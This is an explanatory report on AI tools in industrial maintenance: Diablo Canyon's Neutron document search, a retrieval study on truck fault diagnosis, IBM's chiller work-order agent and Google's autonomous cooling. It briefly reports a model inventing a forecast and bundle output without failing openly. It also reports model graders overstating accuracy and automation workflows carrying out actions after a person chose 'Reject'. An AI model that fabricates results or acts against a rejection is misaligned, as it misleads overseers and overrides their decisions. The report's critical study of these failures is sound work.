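*A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) reports newer results from a simulated underwater vehicle. GPT-5.5 ranked the true cause of a fault first in 75%, 70% and 43% of trials across three test settings. When the fault was small enough to manage, it correctly chose to continue the mission in at least 90% of trials, while Gemma 4 12B aborted the mission in all of them. A test with only serious faults would have given Gemma 4 12B a perfect score for aborting every time.

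## Answers drawn from manuals at Diablo Canyon and Rockwell

Much of the information about a plant's equipment is in procedures, manuals and old reports, rather than in tables where an engineer can look up a fault directly. At Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast, the operator Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) has installed a tool called Neutron Enterprise to search these documents. Atomic Canyon, a startup in nearby San Luis Obispo, makes the tool. When PG&E announced the project in November 2024, it called Neutron the first generative AI installed on site at a US nuclear plant.

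### What Neutron searches and where it runs

The software runs on eight Nvidia H100 processors at the plant, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used*. It has no cloud access, so internal documents don't leave the site. The first users could search only public documents from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports in the third quarter of 2025, along with written summaries. In a later article, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, Jordan Tyman, the project's director at the plant, describes a search tool that covers both collections.

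Staff want to type something like "find valve X" and get that part's whole history without knowing its catalogue number. Commercial models had struggled with nuclear jargon, so Atomic Canyon built a family of search models called FERMI. These are embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, as in IBM's Condition Insight. The company trained them on 53 million pages from the NRC's document database, using 20,000 processor hours on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge.

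FERMI finds text, and a language model writes the answers. Richard Klafter, Atomic Canyon's head of engineering, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that such a model hallucinates when it receives the wrong content. The company therefore worked on search first.

A search model that does well on the regulator's documents may do worse on the plant's own, which can include handwritten notes and local abbreviations. The plant's collection is also much larger. The laboratory's article gives a figure of about 2 billion pages, which would mean adding roughly 110,000 pages a day for fifty years. That figure may be wrong, and if it is right, it probably includes many copies. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, has spoken of millions.

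Neutron has no part in running the reactors. On the five-degree scale of delegation, it informs, and a person does the diagnosis.

### From a question to a cited answer

A retrieval system retrieves passages that resemble the question, and an error can enter at several points between the archive and the answer. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International nevertheless describes Neutron as scanning the plant's private servers and retrieving "the exact answer".

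In an invented example, an engineer asks how tightly to fasten the cover bolts on a valve. Revision 11 of the procedure gave 45 newton-metres, but the plant has since changed the gasket, and revision 12 gives 35.

Most of the work happens before anyone asks. Character-recognition software turns scanned pages into text. Other software cuts the text into passages and computes an embedding for each one. When the question arrives, it gets an embedding too, and the system ranks the passages by how closely they match, usually with

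similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|),

where q is the question's list of numbers and p the passage's. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The best few passages go to the language model with the question. The model writes an answer, and the software attaches the document and page it came from.

| Where the error enters | What happens | What would reveal it |
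|---|---|---|
| Character recognition | The software reads 35 as 85 | Looking at the scanned page, not the extracted text |
| Search, wrong document | The passage concerns the same valve on the plant's other reactor | Comparing the equipment number |
| Search, old revision | The passage comes from revision 11 | Checking which revision is in force |
| Reading by the model | The model takes the number from the next row of the table, or omits a condition | Reading the cited passage |

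Character recognition is a concern because the plant made many of its PDFs from microfiche and other obsolete formats, as Lauderdale told Utility Dive. Misread numbers are usually harder to notice than misread words because they still look like valid numbers.

A search can easily return the old revision, because revisions 11 and 12 have nearly the same text and therefore nearly the same embeddings. Revision 11 might score 0.88 and revision 12 might score 0.87, which would put the old one first. Better training of the embedding model won't fix this, because both passages are about the question. The software needs a separate record of which revision is in force, and it has to exclude the others before it searches. An engineer investigating an old repair will sometimes want revision 11, so it must also be possible to turn the filter off.

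Klafter's team doubled the amount of text FERMI can take in at once. This allows longer passages, which roughly halves the number to index and makes the search about twice as fast. Longer passages should also keep a warning with the step it applies to, but they cover more topics, so their embeddings may match a narrow question less well.

Citations help with some of these errors. iGrow News (2026) reports that a newer Atomic Canyon product for the whole industry cites sources with its answers, and an engineer who opens the cited page will catch a misread table. But the citation to revision 11 would be accurate and still would not show that the search had missed a later bulletin.

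Lauderdale considers document search a low-risk use. He told The Markup that workers can go back to searching the old way if the tool fails to find something. That works when the tool finds nothing, but an engineer who gets a plausible answer from a cancelled procedure has no reason to search again. The Markup adds that a wrong summary wouldn't alter the underlying document, but this limits the damage only if someone reads the document.

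### Hours spent searching and hours saved

The best-known figure about Neutron is an estimate of staff search time before the tool was introduced. Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, said that staff "probably" spend about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures. That equals the time of seven or eight full-time employees, at 2,000 working hours a year each. The Markup doesn't report how PG&E arrived at the estimate.

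PG&E forecast that the tool would cut search times "from hours to seconds", according to World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon*. But Zawalick told Utility Dive that same month that the company wouldn't have hard data until the tool had been in use for some time. In the later Oak Ridge article, she reported increased productivity "in certain areas" and a very high return on the time invested, but gave no figures. PG&E doesn't seem to have published a measured saving since.

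At the plant, a problem with a single valve led to an investigation that took staff away from their regular duties for six months, which one supervisor described as "a hundred and eighty-one working days". The word "working" is probably a slip, since six months is about 181 calendar days and 181 working days would be more than eight months. More importantly, neither the supervisor nor Zawalick said how much of that time was spent searching. Engineers investigating a valve also have to inspect it, test it and agree on a cause, and a faster search doesn't help with those tasks.

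Atomic Canyon's accuracy claim is similarly hard to use. The company told reporters that FERMI's results are 40% more accurate than "existing solutions", without naming them. If that means 40% more correct results, FERMI would be right 70% of the time where an older system was right half the time. On that reading, the older system can't have been right more than about 71% of the time, because a 40% improvement on that is 100%.

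PG&E could settle most of this with a small test. It could take fifty real questions from engineers, have some staff answer them with Neutron and others with the old databases, and time how long each group takes to find the answers and confirm them in the current documents. Each group's error rate would be at least as useful as its time.

### The dispute over wider use

Zawalick calls Neutron a "copilot" and says it is not a "decision-maker". Lauderdale said in The Markup that there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now".

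Few critics objected to the search tool itself. Tamara Kneese, who directs a climate and technology programme at the research nonprofit Data & Society, agreed that AI could make a narrow document search more efficient, but said, "I don't really trust that it would stop there." She also thought PG&E's use of generative AI in a nuclear setting deserved more scrutiny. Dawn Addis, who represents the area in the California State Assembly, said she had many unanswered questions about safety, oversight and jobs, and wanted guardrails. Other local and state politicians mostly welcomed the tool in its limited form.

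Oversight started late. The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state-appointed group that reviews the plant's operations, learned of the deal from the news. After two fact-finding visits, it called the use of AI positive and had no safety concerns at that point. Atomic Canyon was briefing the NRC voluntarily.

Kneese's prediction was easy to make because PG&E had already described wider uses. In November 2024, Zawalick said possible uses included data analysis, maintenance, operations, design and engineering. Events since then support parts of both positions.

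Plant staff still describe a narrow role for Neutron. KCBX (2026), a local radio station, reported on a February meeting at which a consultant to the safety committee described a demonstration of the tool from the previous December. Staff had emphasised to him that a person makes the decisions and validates the information. But Tyman told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the next step was to use the tool in developing procedures, training and assessments. Using it to help write procedures could weaken the main protection against a wrong summary, which is that the engineer can check the summary against a procedure that people wrote and approved. If a model drafts the procedure and a reviewer misses a mistake, a later search will return that mistake with a valid citation.

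In August 2026, after a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon and three industry organisations launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for plants across the US. NIVA answers questions from industry guidance and searches reports of past events at other plants. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that Atomic Canyon hopes to sell more plant-specific systems like the one at Diablo Canyon. In World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), the company says these systems connect to a station's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records.

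A troubleshooting assistant is planned next. Robert Austin of the Electric Power Research Institute, one of the three organisations, presented it to the regulator in March. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), his slide deck, describes "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". In the slides, the module was scheduled for the second quarter of 2026, but by August the developers were aiming for a pilot later in the year. PG&E sits on the project's oversight committee.

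This would move the software at least one degree up the scale, from informing to recommending. Its output would also become harder to check. An engineer can validate an answer about bolts by opening one page, but validating a plan for a degraded pump requires considering what the plan leaves out, which takes much of the knowledge needed to write it. Austin's slides carry a notice that every screenshot shows "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT", which is sensible in a presentation, but in a plant somebody has to verify the output.

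So far, none of these uses involves controlling a plant. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October article in IEEE Spectrum, which reports that AI has been offered this year for nearly all of the 94 US reactors and accepted for most. The article adds that the language models from Atomic Canyon and its competitor Nuclearn provide information to people and are kept out of plant operations. Kneese was therefore right that the use would widen, but PG&E and Atomic Canyon have so far kept to the limit they stressed most. Within that limit, the models can still give plenty of advice that engineers act on.

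### Colleagues' knowledge at Rockwell's Singapore factory

*Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how* (Lim, 2026), an article on Microsoft's news site, describes an assistant for technicians at the Singapore factory of Rockwell Automation, an American maker of industrial control equipment. The assistant draws on the machines' instruction manuals, data from the factory's production software and what the technicians' colleagues know. Colleagues' knowledge lacks the revision numbers that a nuclear plant's procedures have. When a machine stalled, Mangleswaran Mahalingam, an engineering assistant there, used to leaf through hundreds of manual pages to find the error code and its recommended fix.

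Experienced technicians know things that no manual contains, such as that a certain error code on a certain machine nearly always means a dirty sensor. These tips are probably even more useful at a factory like Rockwell's, which makes many different products in small batches, so any one technician sees a given fault less often. But tips are harder to control than procedures. A software update may have made a tip outdated, or the tip may silence an alarm without fixing the cause. If a colleague's tip conflicts with the manual, the assistant should show both and label them. Including a name and date with the tip would at least let the technician ask the person who gave it.

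Mistakes show up faster in the factory than in the nuclear plant. If a suggested fix is wrong, the machine usually stays stalled, and the technician tries something else. At the plant, a valve cover fastened with the wrong force may hold for months before it leaks. The same error rate could therefore be acceptable for restarting a machine but far too high for work on a valve.

It is unclear how often Rockwell's assistant is right. The World Economic Forum added the factory to its network of advanced manufacturers in June 2026, which ABI Research attributes to productivity gained through data and AI. That recognition covers the whole site, so it can't show what the assistant contributed. It is also unclear whether technicians who always ask the assistant will still learn to diagnose machines themselves.

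### A test with and without retrieval

Neither company has published an accuracy figure for its tool, but a 2025 study measured accuracy on a similar task, diagnosing faults in army trucks. Lukens, Bishof and colleagues, in *An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, used a 1998 operator's manual that lists 224 faults in 22 vehicle systems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turned faults from the manual into 300 descriptions that a driver might report, such as "truck feels sluggish and struggles to accelerate". GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, then had to suggest the fault behind each description.

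In the main comparison, the model had to choose from the manual's list of faults. The researchers gave it either no further help or passages from the manual in one of three forms. They also tried a plain search that returned the closest-matching faults without a language model. An answer counted as correct if its suggestions included the true fault. The printed examples contain five suggestions.

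| Method | True fault among the suggestions | Right vehicle system among the suggestions | Seconds per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 86.3% | 95.7% | 117 |
| Model alone | 69.6% | 87.0% | 301 |
| Model with raw passages | 64.3% | 87.3% | 323 |
| Model with cleaned passages | 62.3% | 91.3% | 334 |
| Model with one record per fault | 57.3% | 90.7% | 334 |

Retrieval made the model worse at naming the exact fault, and the tidiest version of the manual gave the lowest score. With 300 problems, the 5-point loss from raw passages could be due to chance, but the 12-point loss in the last row is too large for that. The search worked well. If the last version used the same search as the first row, the model was given the right record about 86% of the time and still left the fault off its list in at least 29% of cases. Most of the errors would then be the kind in the last row of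 the earlier table, where the system finds the right passage but the model misuses it.

The model still usually found the right part of the truck. Many of the 224 faults are nearly alike, and passages about several similar faults may have led it to choose the wrong one. Lukens and colleagues found that in 16.7% of cases, which they labelled "RAG adds noise", the search and the model were each right on their own but most of the combined versions failed.

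Search did best when the driver's words resembled the manual's, as with "cab does not raise" and "Cab Will Not Raise". But when a driver reported that the temperature gauge had risen into the red zone, search returned faults about temperature indicators, while the model alone correctly chose "Engine overheats".

The design favours search, because GPT-4.1 had the manual's text when it wrote the drivers' reports and probably reused more of its wording than real drivers would. The model working alone may have had an advantage too, because the manual is public and was probably in its training data. Diablo Canyon's internal procedures wouldn't be in that data, so a model would need retrieval to answer from them. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, and a current model would very likely make better use of the retrieved passages.

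In another task, the model answered without the list of faults, and retrieval helped a little. The average overlap between the model's best suggestion and the manual's wording rose from 0.25 to about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also report a "hallucination rate" of 94.4% without retrieval and 77–79% with it. This rate includes some reasonable suggestions, because they counted every suggestion that didn't closely match the name of a fault in the manual. For example, when a driver found a lot of water in the air tanks, the model suggested clogged drain lines. That is a reasonable cause, but it counted as a hallucination because the manual lists faults by what the driver sees.

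GPT-3.5 Turbo also graded the answers, but did so poorly. In the free-answer task, it judged that every method had produced a correct suggestion for at least 98% of the problems. When the model had to choose from the list, the grader gave the last method 84.7%, but the true score was 57.3%, so a developer without the answer key would have thought the system was much more accurate than it was.

The methods failed on different problems, and all five missed the fault in only 3.7% of cases. A perfect way of choosing between them would have found the fault in 96.3% of cases, ten percentage points more than search alone. No perfect way of choosing exists, but a screen could show the search results first, with the model's suggestions beside them. The driver with the overheating engine would then see the right fault, and the driver whose cab won't rise would still see the right one.

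## A chiller maintenance agent and the step from advice to work order

Someone has to turn a correct answer from a manual into a job before anything is repaired. In the usual process, as described in IBM's *7 steps for managing the work order process*, someone submits a request, the maintenance department considers whether the work is feasible and what it needs, and an approved request becomes a work order. An agent can prepare the request and, if the software allows it, create the work order without approval.

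*An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes an agent that analyses and recommends work orders for chillers. Zhou and Patel work at IBM, and the work orders come from its Maximo software.

### The agent's records and working cycle

The records cover 11 chillers and include 4,392 work orders, 1,995 alerts from fixed rules and 542 anomalies flagged by machine learning. The old work orders had no usable labels, only short descriptions full of jargon. Zhou and Patel therefore had a language model draft failure and maintenance codes from an international standard on reliability data. Software then assigned these 137 codes to the old orders, and a model suggested which codes belonged with which alert rules.

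Anyone who later approves an order relies on these labels, probably without seeing how the software chose them. The chillers have 77 alert rules but only 46 links from rules to codes, so if each link concerns one rule, at least 31 rules have no link to a failure code.

The agent works in a cycle of thought, action and observation. In one example, a user asks for a machine's preventive work orders from 2017. The agent first reasons that it should fetch all the orders and then filter them. It writes Python code to do this, runs it and reads the result or the error message. It then plans to save the list to a file.

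The cycle can run for 20 steps. Afterwards, a reviewing model grades the attempt as accomplished, partially accomplished or not accomplished. If the attempt failed, the software can add the reviewer's comments to the instructions and start again with a setting that makes the agent's output more varied.

### Thirty-six tasks

The researchers wrote 36 requests and tested two models from 2024 on them. IBM's small Granite model completed 72% in a single round, and the much larger Mistral Large completed 56%. A request counted as completed if the reviewing model accepted the answer and the researchers confirmed that the agent had called the right functions with the right inputs. The agent therefore followed a sound procedure in these cases, but the job it recommended could still be wrong for the chiller.

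Zhou and Patel list each failure and assign 34 of the 36 requests to categories, so readers can split the scores by type of work.

| Type of request | Requests | Granite completed | Mistral Large completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve or summarise records | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Analyse alerts or review past problems | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Predict, recommend or bundle orders, or detect failures early | 13 | 6 | 5 |

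Both models did worst on the requests closest to a new work order. Thirteen requests is a small sample, but a company that judged the agent by its overall score would overestimate how well it handles them.

Most of the failures were programming errors, such as an undefined variable or a badly formatted file. Newer models make fewer of these, and an engineer who gets an error message at least knows that the answer is missing. One of Mistral Large's failures was more worrying because it would create duplicate orders in a live system. The agent was asked to watch Chiller 9 for fouling and recommend a corrective order if nobody had already raised one, but it didn't check for existing orders.

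Granite completed more requests when it had more rounds. In a separate run, it completed 24 requests with one round and 29 with five. Without the reasoning step, it completed 12 with one round and 20 with five.

The researchers also removed the ready-made analysis functions to see whether Mistral Large could write its own. It could filter and summarise orders, but when asked to bundle them, it made up the output until the instructions explained how. It couldn't predict the next order, and with the most detailed instructions it returned an invented forecast instead of failing openly.

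### Forecasts and bundles

The ready-made forecasting function uses a Markov model, which considers only the latest job. From two years of orders, it estimates

probability that job B follows job A = times B followed A ÷ times any job followed A,

and picks the most probable successor. It named the next job correctly 29.4% of the time for Chiller 9 and 65.4% for Chiller 13. These figures sound useful until one looks at the mix of jobs. Refrigerant management made up 30.4% of Chiller 9's orders, and routine maintenance made up 68.3% of Chiller 13's. If the test orders had the same mix, a planner who gave the most common answer every time would have done slightly better than the model. The agent can call this function perfectly and still return a forecast of little value.

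Bundling combines corrective jobs so that a chiller has to stop only once. The function sorts past orders by completion date and adds each order to the current bundle if it came soon enough after the previous one. This time limit applies only between consecutive orders, so six orders at six-day intervals form a single bundle that spans 30 days. One of the test requests is for bundles that fit within two weeks, which this method doesn't guarantee. The method also groups jobs regardless of type, so a refrigerant leak and a faulty display could end up in the same bundle.

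### Where a person approves

Zhou and Patel do not describe an approval step. They present the output as recommendations for managers and engineers, but they also write about automating "work order processing".

A companion paper on the deployed version, *Deployed AI Agents for Industrial Asset Management*, is clearer. Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya write that the agent returns recommended orders to the maintenance system "for review and approval". Elsewhere they describe it as "issuing a concrete work order", so the line between advice and a work order depends on how the company has set up the maintenance system. The agent runs at a data centre in Poughkeepsie, New York, where engineers reported 25–40% faster diagnostics. This is a user estimate of speed, published by the vendor. The share of recommended orders that engineers changed or refused would be a better measure of the approval step.

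### The 2024 prototype built on GE Vernova's cases

*Large Language Model Agents as Prognostics and Health Management Copilots* (Lukens, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier design that left more of the decision with people. One of the four authors worked at GE Vernova, which makes power equipment and sells monitoring software, and the other three worked at the US firm LMI. They took 394 past cases from GE Vernova's marketing pages and ran the prototype on laptops, so it was never part of a working plant.

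When monitoring software raised an alert, GPT-3.5 wrote a ten-step plan for finding the cause, with the least invasive checks first. People at the plant would then investigate, decide what was wrong and write the work order. In one case, the temperature of a gas turbine's bearing had risen from 101 to 118 °C because the bearing was misaligned. The model's plan reached the bearing at step five, or at step two when the model was also given similar past cases. A wrong guess early in such a plan sends a technician to check an oil gauge, which is far less serious than the needless dismantling of a machine that a wrong work order can cause.

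A second GPT-3.5 agent, which was given the true fault, judged whether each plan would have found it. In a sample of 24 results, the agent judged that 95.8% of the plans would have done so, while a human expert put the figure at 70.8%. The two agreed only a quarter of the time on which step would reveal the fault. The sample is small and the expert was one of the authors, but the gap shows that letting the second agent approve plans in place of a person would have been risky.

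The cases were also all successes that GE Vernova had chosen to advertise, so the prototype was never tested on false alerts. Many alerts in a real control room are false, and the best plan is often to stop after the first check.

### What makes an approval a decision

Suppose the evaporator approach on Chiller 9 is too high. The approach is the temperature gap between the refrigerant and the chilled water leaving the evaporator, and a large gap usually means low refrigerant or dirty tubes. Zhou and Patel counted the jobs that fell within two months of such alerts. Vibration analysis came first with 37.3%, and adding refrigerant was fourth with 13.0%. Vibration analysis is a routine check that falls close to almost any alert, and there were 301 such pairings for 183 alerts, so the count includes many coincidences. An agent that ranked jobs by this count would wrongly recommend vibration analysis.

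A planner can notice a mistake in the agent's recommendation only if the approval screen shows the evidence behind it. "Recommended: vibration analysis" and a button are not enough. The planner needs the temperature trend, the date of the last refrigerant top-up and the original text of past work orders, because the codes on those orders may be wrong. The screen should also list what the agent couldn't establish. *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems* (Maldeniya, 2026) recommends keeping unresolved constraints visible and asking separately whether the repair suits the fault and whether the plant can carry it out now.

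A planner also needs alternatives. SAP's product page *Increase maintenance planner productivity by 40%* describes software that suggests several past orders for the planner to choose from and copy. Several suggestions are better than one, but past orders are all for work that was carried out, so the list leaves out the option of doing nothing. For Chiller 9, the screen could offer a refrigerant check, tube cleaning and another week of observation, with the consequences of being wrong beside each.

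The time needed to review a work order depends on the job. An order to change a filter may take a minute to check, but an order to overhaul a compressor may require a call to the technician who last opened it.

Planners need to know that nobody will blame them for refusing a work order that later proves to have been right, and the software must not carry out an order they have refused. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, replayed 59 public automation workflows and found four that carried out the action after a person had chosen "Reject". The approval screen gave no sign of the fault, so plant staff should test the reject button before relying on it.

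Reasons are worth recording because they often contain facts the agent lacks, as they did when practitioners overrode Condition Insight. *RecSys Factory* (2026), which concerns software for online recommendations, kept human approval partly because operators based decisions on upcoming campaigns or regulatory freezes that nobody had entered into the system.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that a record that "Alice approved" is not enough, because it doesn't identify what Alice saw. In their design, the software stores the evidence on the screen, the exact text of the proposed action and the decision to approve, edit or reject. A separate program holds the password for carrying out the action and does so only if the stored approval matches the action. If the agent changed "inspect the compressor" to "replace the compressor" after Alice approved,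 the order would not go out. The researchers tested the record-keeping on past code reviews, translations and writing suggestions, so its use in maintenance is still an idea.

### How approval becomes a formality

A work order that takes effect by default can become final before the planner sees it. Under the four-hour veto in the scale of delegation, an order drafted at two in the morning is final at six, before the day shift arrives. Many forms also favor approval because people have to give a reason only when they refuse, so refusing means writing a paragraph while approving takes one click. Asking for a brief reason in both cases removes that difference.

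A bundle has the planner decide on several orders with one button. If each order in a bundle of six has a 90% chance of being sound, and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are sound is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so nearly half of such bundles contain at least one bad order. If one order is bad, a planner who can only accept or reject the whole bundle must either let it through or hold up five good ones, and will probably let it through. A separate button for each order solves this but requires more clicks.

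A long queue removes the time to check. The share of orders that a planner can examine is at most

minutes available ÷ (number of orders × minutes per check).

If a planner has two hours a day to check 60 draft orders and each check takes ten minutes, the planner can check 12 of them, or 20%. The planner will leave the other 48 waiting or approve them unread, and the maintenance system will record the unread ones as human decisions. Even a perfectly attentive planner would not have time to check every order properly. The company has to reduce the number of drafts, hire more planners or admit that some orders don't get a review.

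### Google's cooling system, from advice to control

Google took the last of these routes to cool its data centres. The system used neural networks trained on sensor data, not a language model. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a version that recommended settings to operators. It predicted how much energy each combination of settings would use, and other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to rule out unsafe settings. In a live test, it cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

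By 2018, the system was controlling the equipment directly. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the idea came from the operators, who said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The new version chose settings every five minutes, so an operator approving each choice would have had to make 288 decisions a day at each site.

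Google replaced the operator's approval with eight safeguards. Most have a plausible counterpart for work orders.

| Google's safeguard | Possible counterpart for work orders |
|---|---|
| Discard actions with low confidence | Use a confidence score that someone has compared with repair results |
| Check each action in the cloud and again on site | Check in the agent and again in the maintenance system |
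| Monitor continuously for breaches of safety limits | Count duplicate and cancelled orders every day |
| Switch to a neutral state after a breach | Return all new orders to draft |
| Avoid sudden changes during the switch | Let technicians finish jobs in progress |
| Keep the cloud and the site in constant contact | Raise an alarm if the link fails |
| Keep ordinary control rules as a backup | Fall back on repair by calendar |
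| Let a person override at any time | Let a planner cancel an order before work starts |

Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of about 30%, up from 12% at launch nine months earlier. That is less than the 40% from 2016, but the 40% came from a test at one data centre and the 30% from several in regular use. Google had also kept the system within a narrower range of settings for safety, which reduced the savings somewhat. Both the 30% and the 40% are Google's own figures.

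A later trial outside Google produced smaller savings. A similar system ran the chillers of a university campus and a mixed-use building, and saved 9% and 13% compared with the usual controller (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes this evidence as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

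Luo and colleagues also explain that software can guarantee that a command stays within a range, such as keeping a water temperature setting between two values, but not the result, which depends on a prediction being right. A maintenance system could similarly block automatic orders above a certain cost or for safety-critical machines, but it could not guarantee that the remaining orders were needed.

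The precedent is also weaker for work orders because mistakes are harder to notice and undo. A cooling system gets new readings every five minutes and can reverse a poor setting almost at once. Staff may never notice that a bearing replacement was needless, because the pump runs well afterwards. A technician who opens a healthy machine can also introduce a fault.

### The dispute over the last step

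The main argument for automation is that it reduces delay. Oxmaint's *Agentic AI in Maintenance* describes a vibration alarm on a compressor at 2:14 a.m. In the old process, an operator calls a supervisor, who reviews the data, decides whether to act, writes the order, checks for parts and assigns a technician. Oxmaint estimates that this takes 45 minutes to 4 hours and offers an agent that does it without the operator or supervisor. iFactory, another vendor, advertises work orders that arrive "ready for approval or immediate dispatch", with no engineer sorting the alarms first.

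Two articles in the trade magazine Automation World make similar arguments. Veerappan (2026), in *From Sensor Alert To Work Order*, says that automatically converting alerts into work orders helps prevent downtime. Bendigeri (2026), in *Slashing 'Wrench Time'*, goes further and suggests that AI could automate the coordination of repairs and even the repairs themselves.

Oxmaint and iFactory sell this software, and the delays they describe are illustrations, not measurements. Delay is still a real problem, especially at night. But most of the steps in Oxmaint's example are clerical, and an agent could do them in seconds while leaving the decision to the supervisor. The remaining delay would be the time it takes to wake someone and have them look at a prepared page, perhaps fifteen minutes.

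Whether those minutes matter depends on how fast the fault develops. Bearing wear that has built up over forty days can wait until morning. If the compressor will destroy itself within ten minutes, even an automatic work order is too slow, and an automatic trip has to stop the machine. Automatic dispatch has a clear advantage only for faults that develop over a few hours at plants where nobody is available to answer.

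A better argument for automatic work orders is that some jobs are cheap and harmless. A mistaken order to inspect a filter does little harm, and planners who don't have to review such orders have more time for the compressor overhaul. Maldeniya, also writing in Automation World, recommends starting with drafts and expanding automation only after testing the controls. This advice also benefits vendors, because a company must buy the software even to start with drafts.

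Maldeniya also recommends that companies track approval times, manual interventions and what technicians find afterwards. The technicians' findings matter most when deciding which orders no longer need approval, since five hundred approvals in a row without a change might mean either that the agent is reliable or that planners have stopped reading the orders.

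## Experiments on whether people catch wrong advice

A company whose planners have approved five hundred recommendations in a row could check whether they catch wrong advice by mixing in some wrong recommendations and counting how many of those the planners reject. This measures one side of automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define over-reliance by what people do, such as accepting a wrong answer, and treat trust separately. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, includes ignoring right advice. An experiment has to count both mistakes, because a planner who rejected every recommendation would catch all the errors but also reject all the right advice.

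Two experiments had tasks similar to plant work, but neither used a language model or set out to measure how often people catch wrong advice. The studies that did use language models involved medicine, a search-and-rescue game and car software.

### A simulated formaldehyde plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 volunteers to run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and their mean age was 25. The researchers split them into four groups of 23. The first group had paper procedures and saw every alarm. The second also had paper procedures, but software filtered out the less important alarms. The third had the same filter and read the procedures on a screen. The fourth had the filter, the on-screen procedures and an AI aid. The final analysis covers 87 people.

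The aid combined two kinds of AI, neither of them a language model. A dynamic influence diagram, which is a network of probabilities, identified the fault, sometimes before an alarm sounded, and listed the steps to take. Experts had built it from the plant's physical equations. A reinforcement-learning program, trained by trial and error, suggested exact control settings. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that the screen showed an exact setting only if it fell within the range the diagram recommended, and otherwise showed just the range.

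Each participant worked through three faults, which took 15 to 18 minutes each. In the first, the tank's automatic pressure control failed, and the operator had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the operator had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump power while it started. The third began with a cooling fault that could overheat the reactor and that set off a flood of alarms. Adjusting the cooling water by hand didn't solve it, so the operator had to call a supervisor, who sent someone into the plant, and then keep the reactor cool enough until the time was up.

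On the first two faults, the group with the AI aid reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone, and had fewer alarms. The consequences of the second fault were also less serious with the aid. But the two groups' failure rates didn't differ significantly on any of the three faults. Nearly everyone dealt with the first fault successfully, so the aid could hardly have lowered the failure rate there. On the third fault, the only significant difference was that people with the aid acknowledged more alarms, which is not clearly a benefit.

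Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success, and the models disagree about the hardest fault.

| Support | Second fault, Bayesian network | Second fault, logistic regression | Third fault, Bayesian network | Third fault, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms, paper procedures | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| Filtered alarms, paper procedures | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
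| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| The same, with the AI aid | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

The logistic regression has a single coefficient for the group, so it treats the four kinds of support as points on a scale from 1 to 4, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise from the first group to the last. The Bayesian network doesn't have this restriction, so its ranking is probably closer to what happened.

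Amazu and colleagues suggest on this basis that paper procedures with filtered alarms may work better than AI in very complex situations. But each group had just over 20 people, so the gap between 52% and 31% has a standard error of about 15 points and could easily be due to chance. The researchers made nine comparisons of failures between groups, and the only significant difference was between the first two groups on the third fault (p = 0.034). If none of the support had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%.

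The experiment can't show whether people would have caught wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the software's suggested setting as ideal and counted any departure from it as an error, so an operator who rejected a suggestion for a good reason would have scored worse. The third fault came closest to testing wrong advice, because the software at first recommended the cooling-water adjustment that doesn't work. The researchers don't report how long people kept trying it.

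Eye tracking gives some indirect evidence. People with the aid looked more at the suggestion box and less at the procedures. Individuals varied a lot. Abbas and colleagues describe one participant who relied on the AI's instructions alone, another who relied on the on-screen procedures, and a third who compared the two. The group with the aid reported a lower workload but scored lower on situational awareness. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, describe the same trade-off and warn that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the guidance. An operator who knows less about the state of the plant is probably less able to recognise a bad suggestion, but nobody tested that here.

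### A machine-tool circuit with random probabilities

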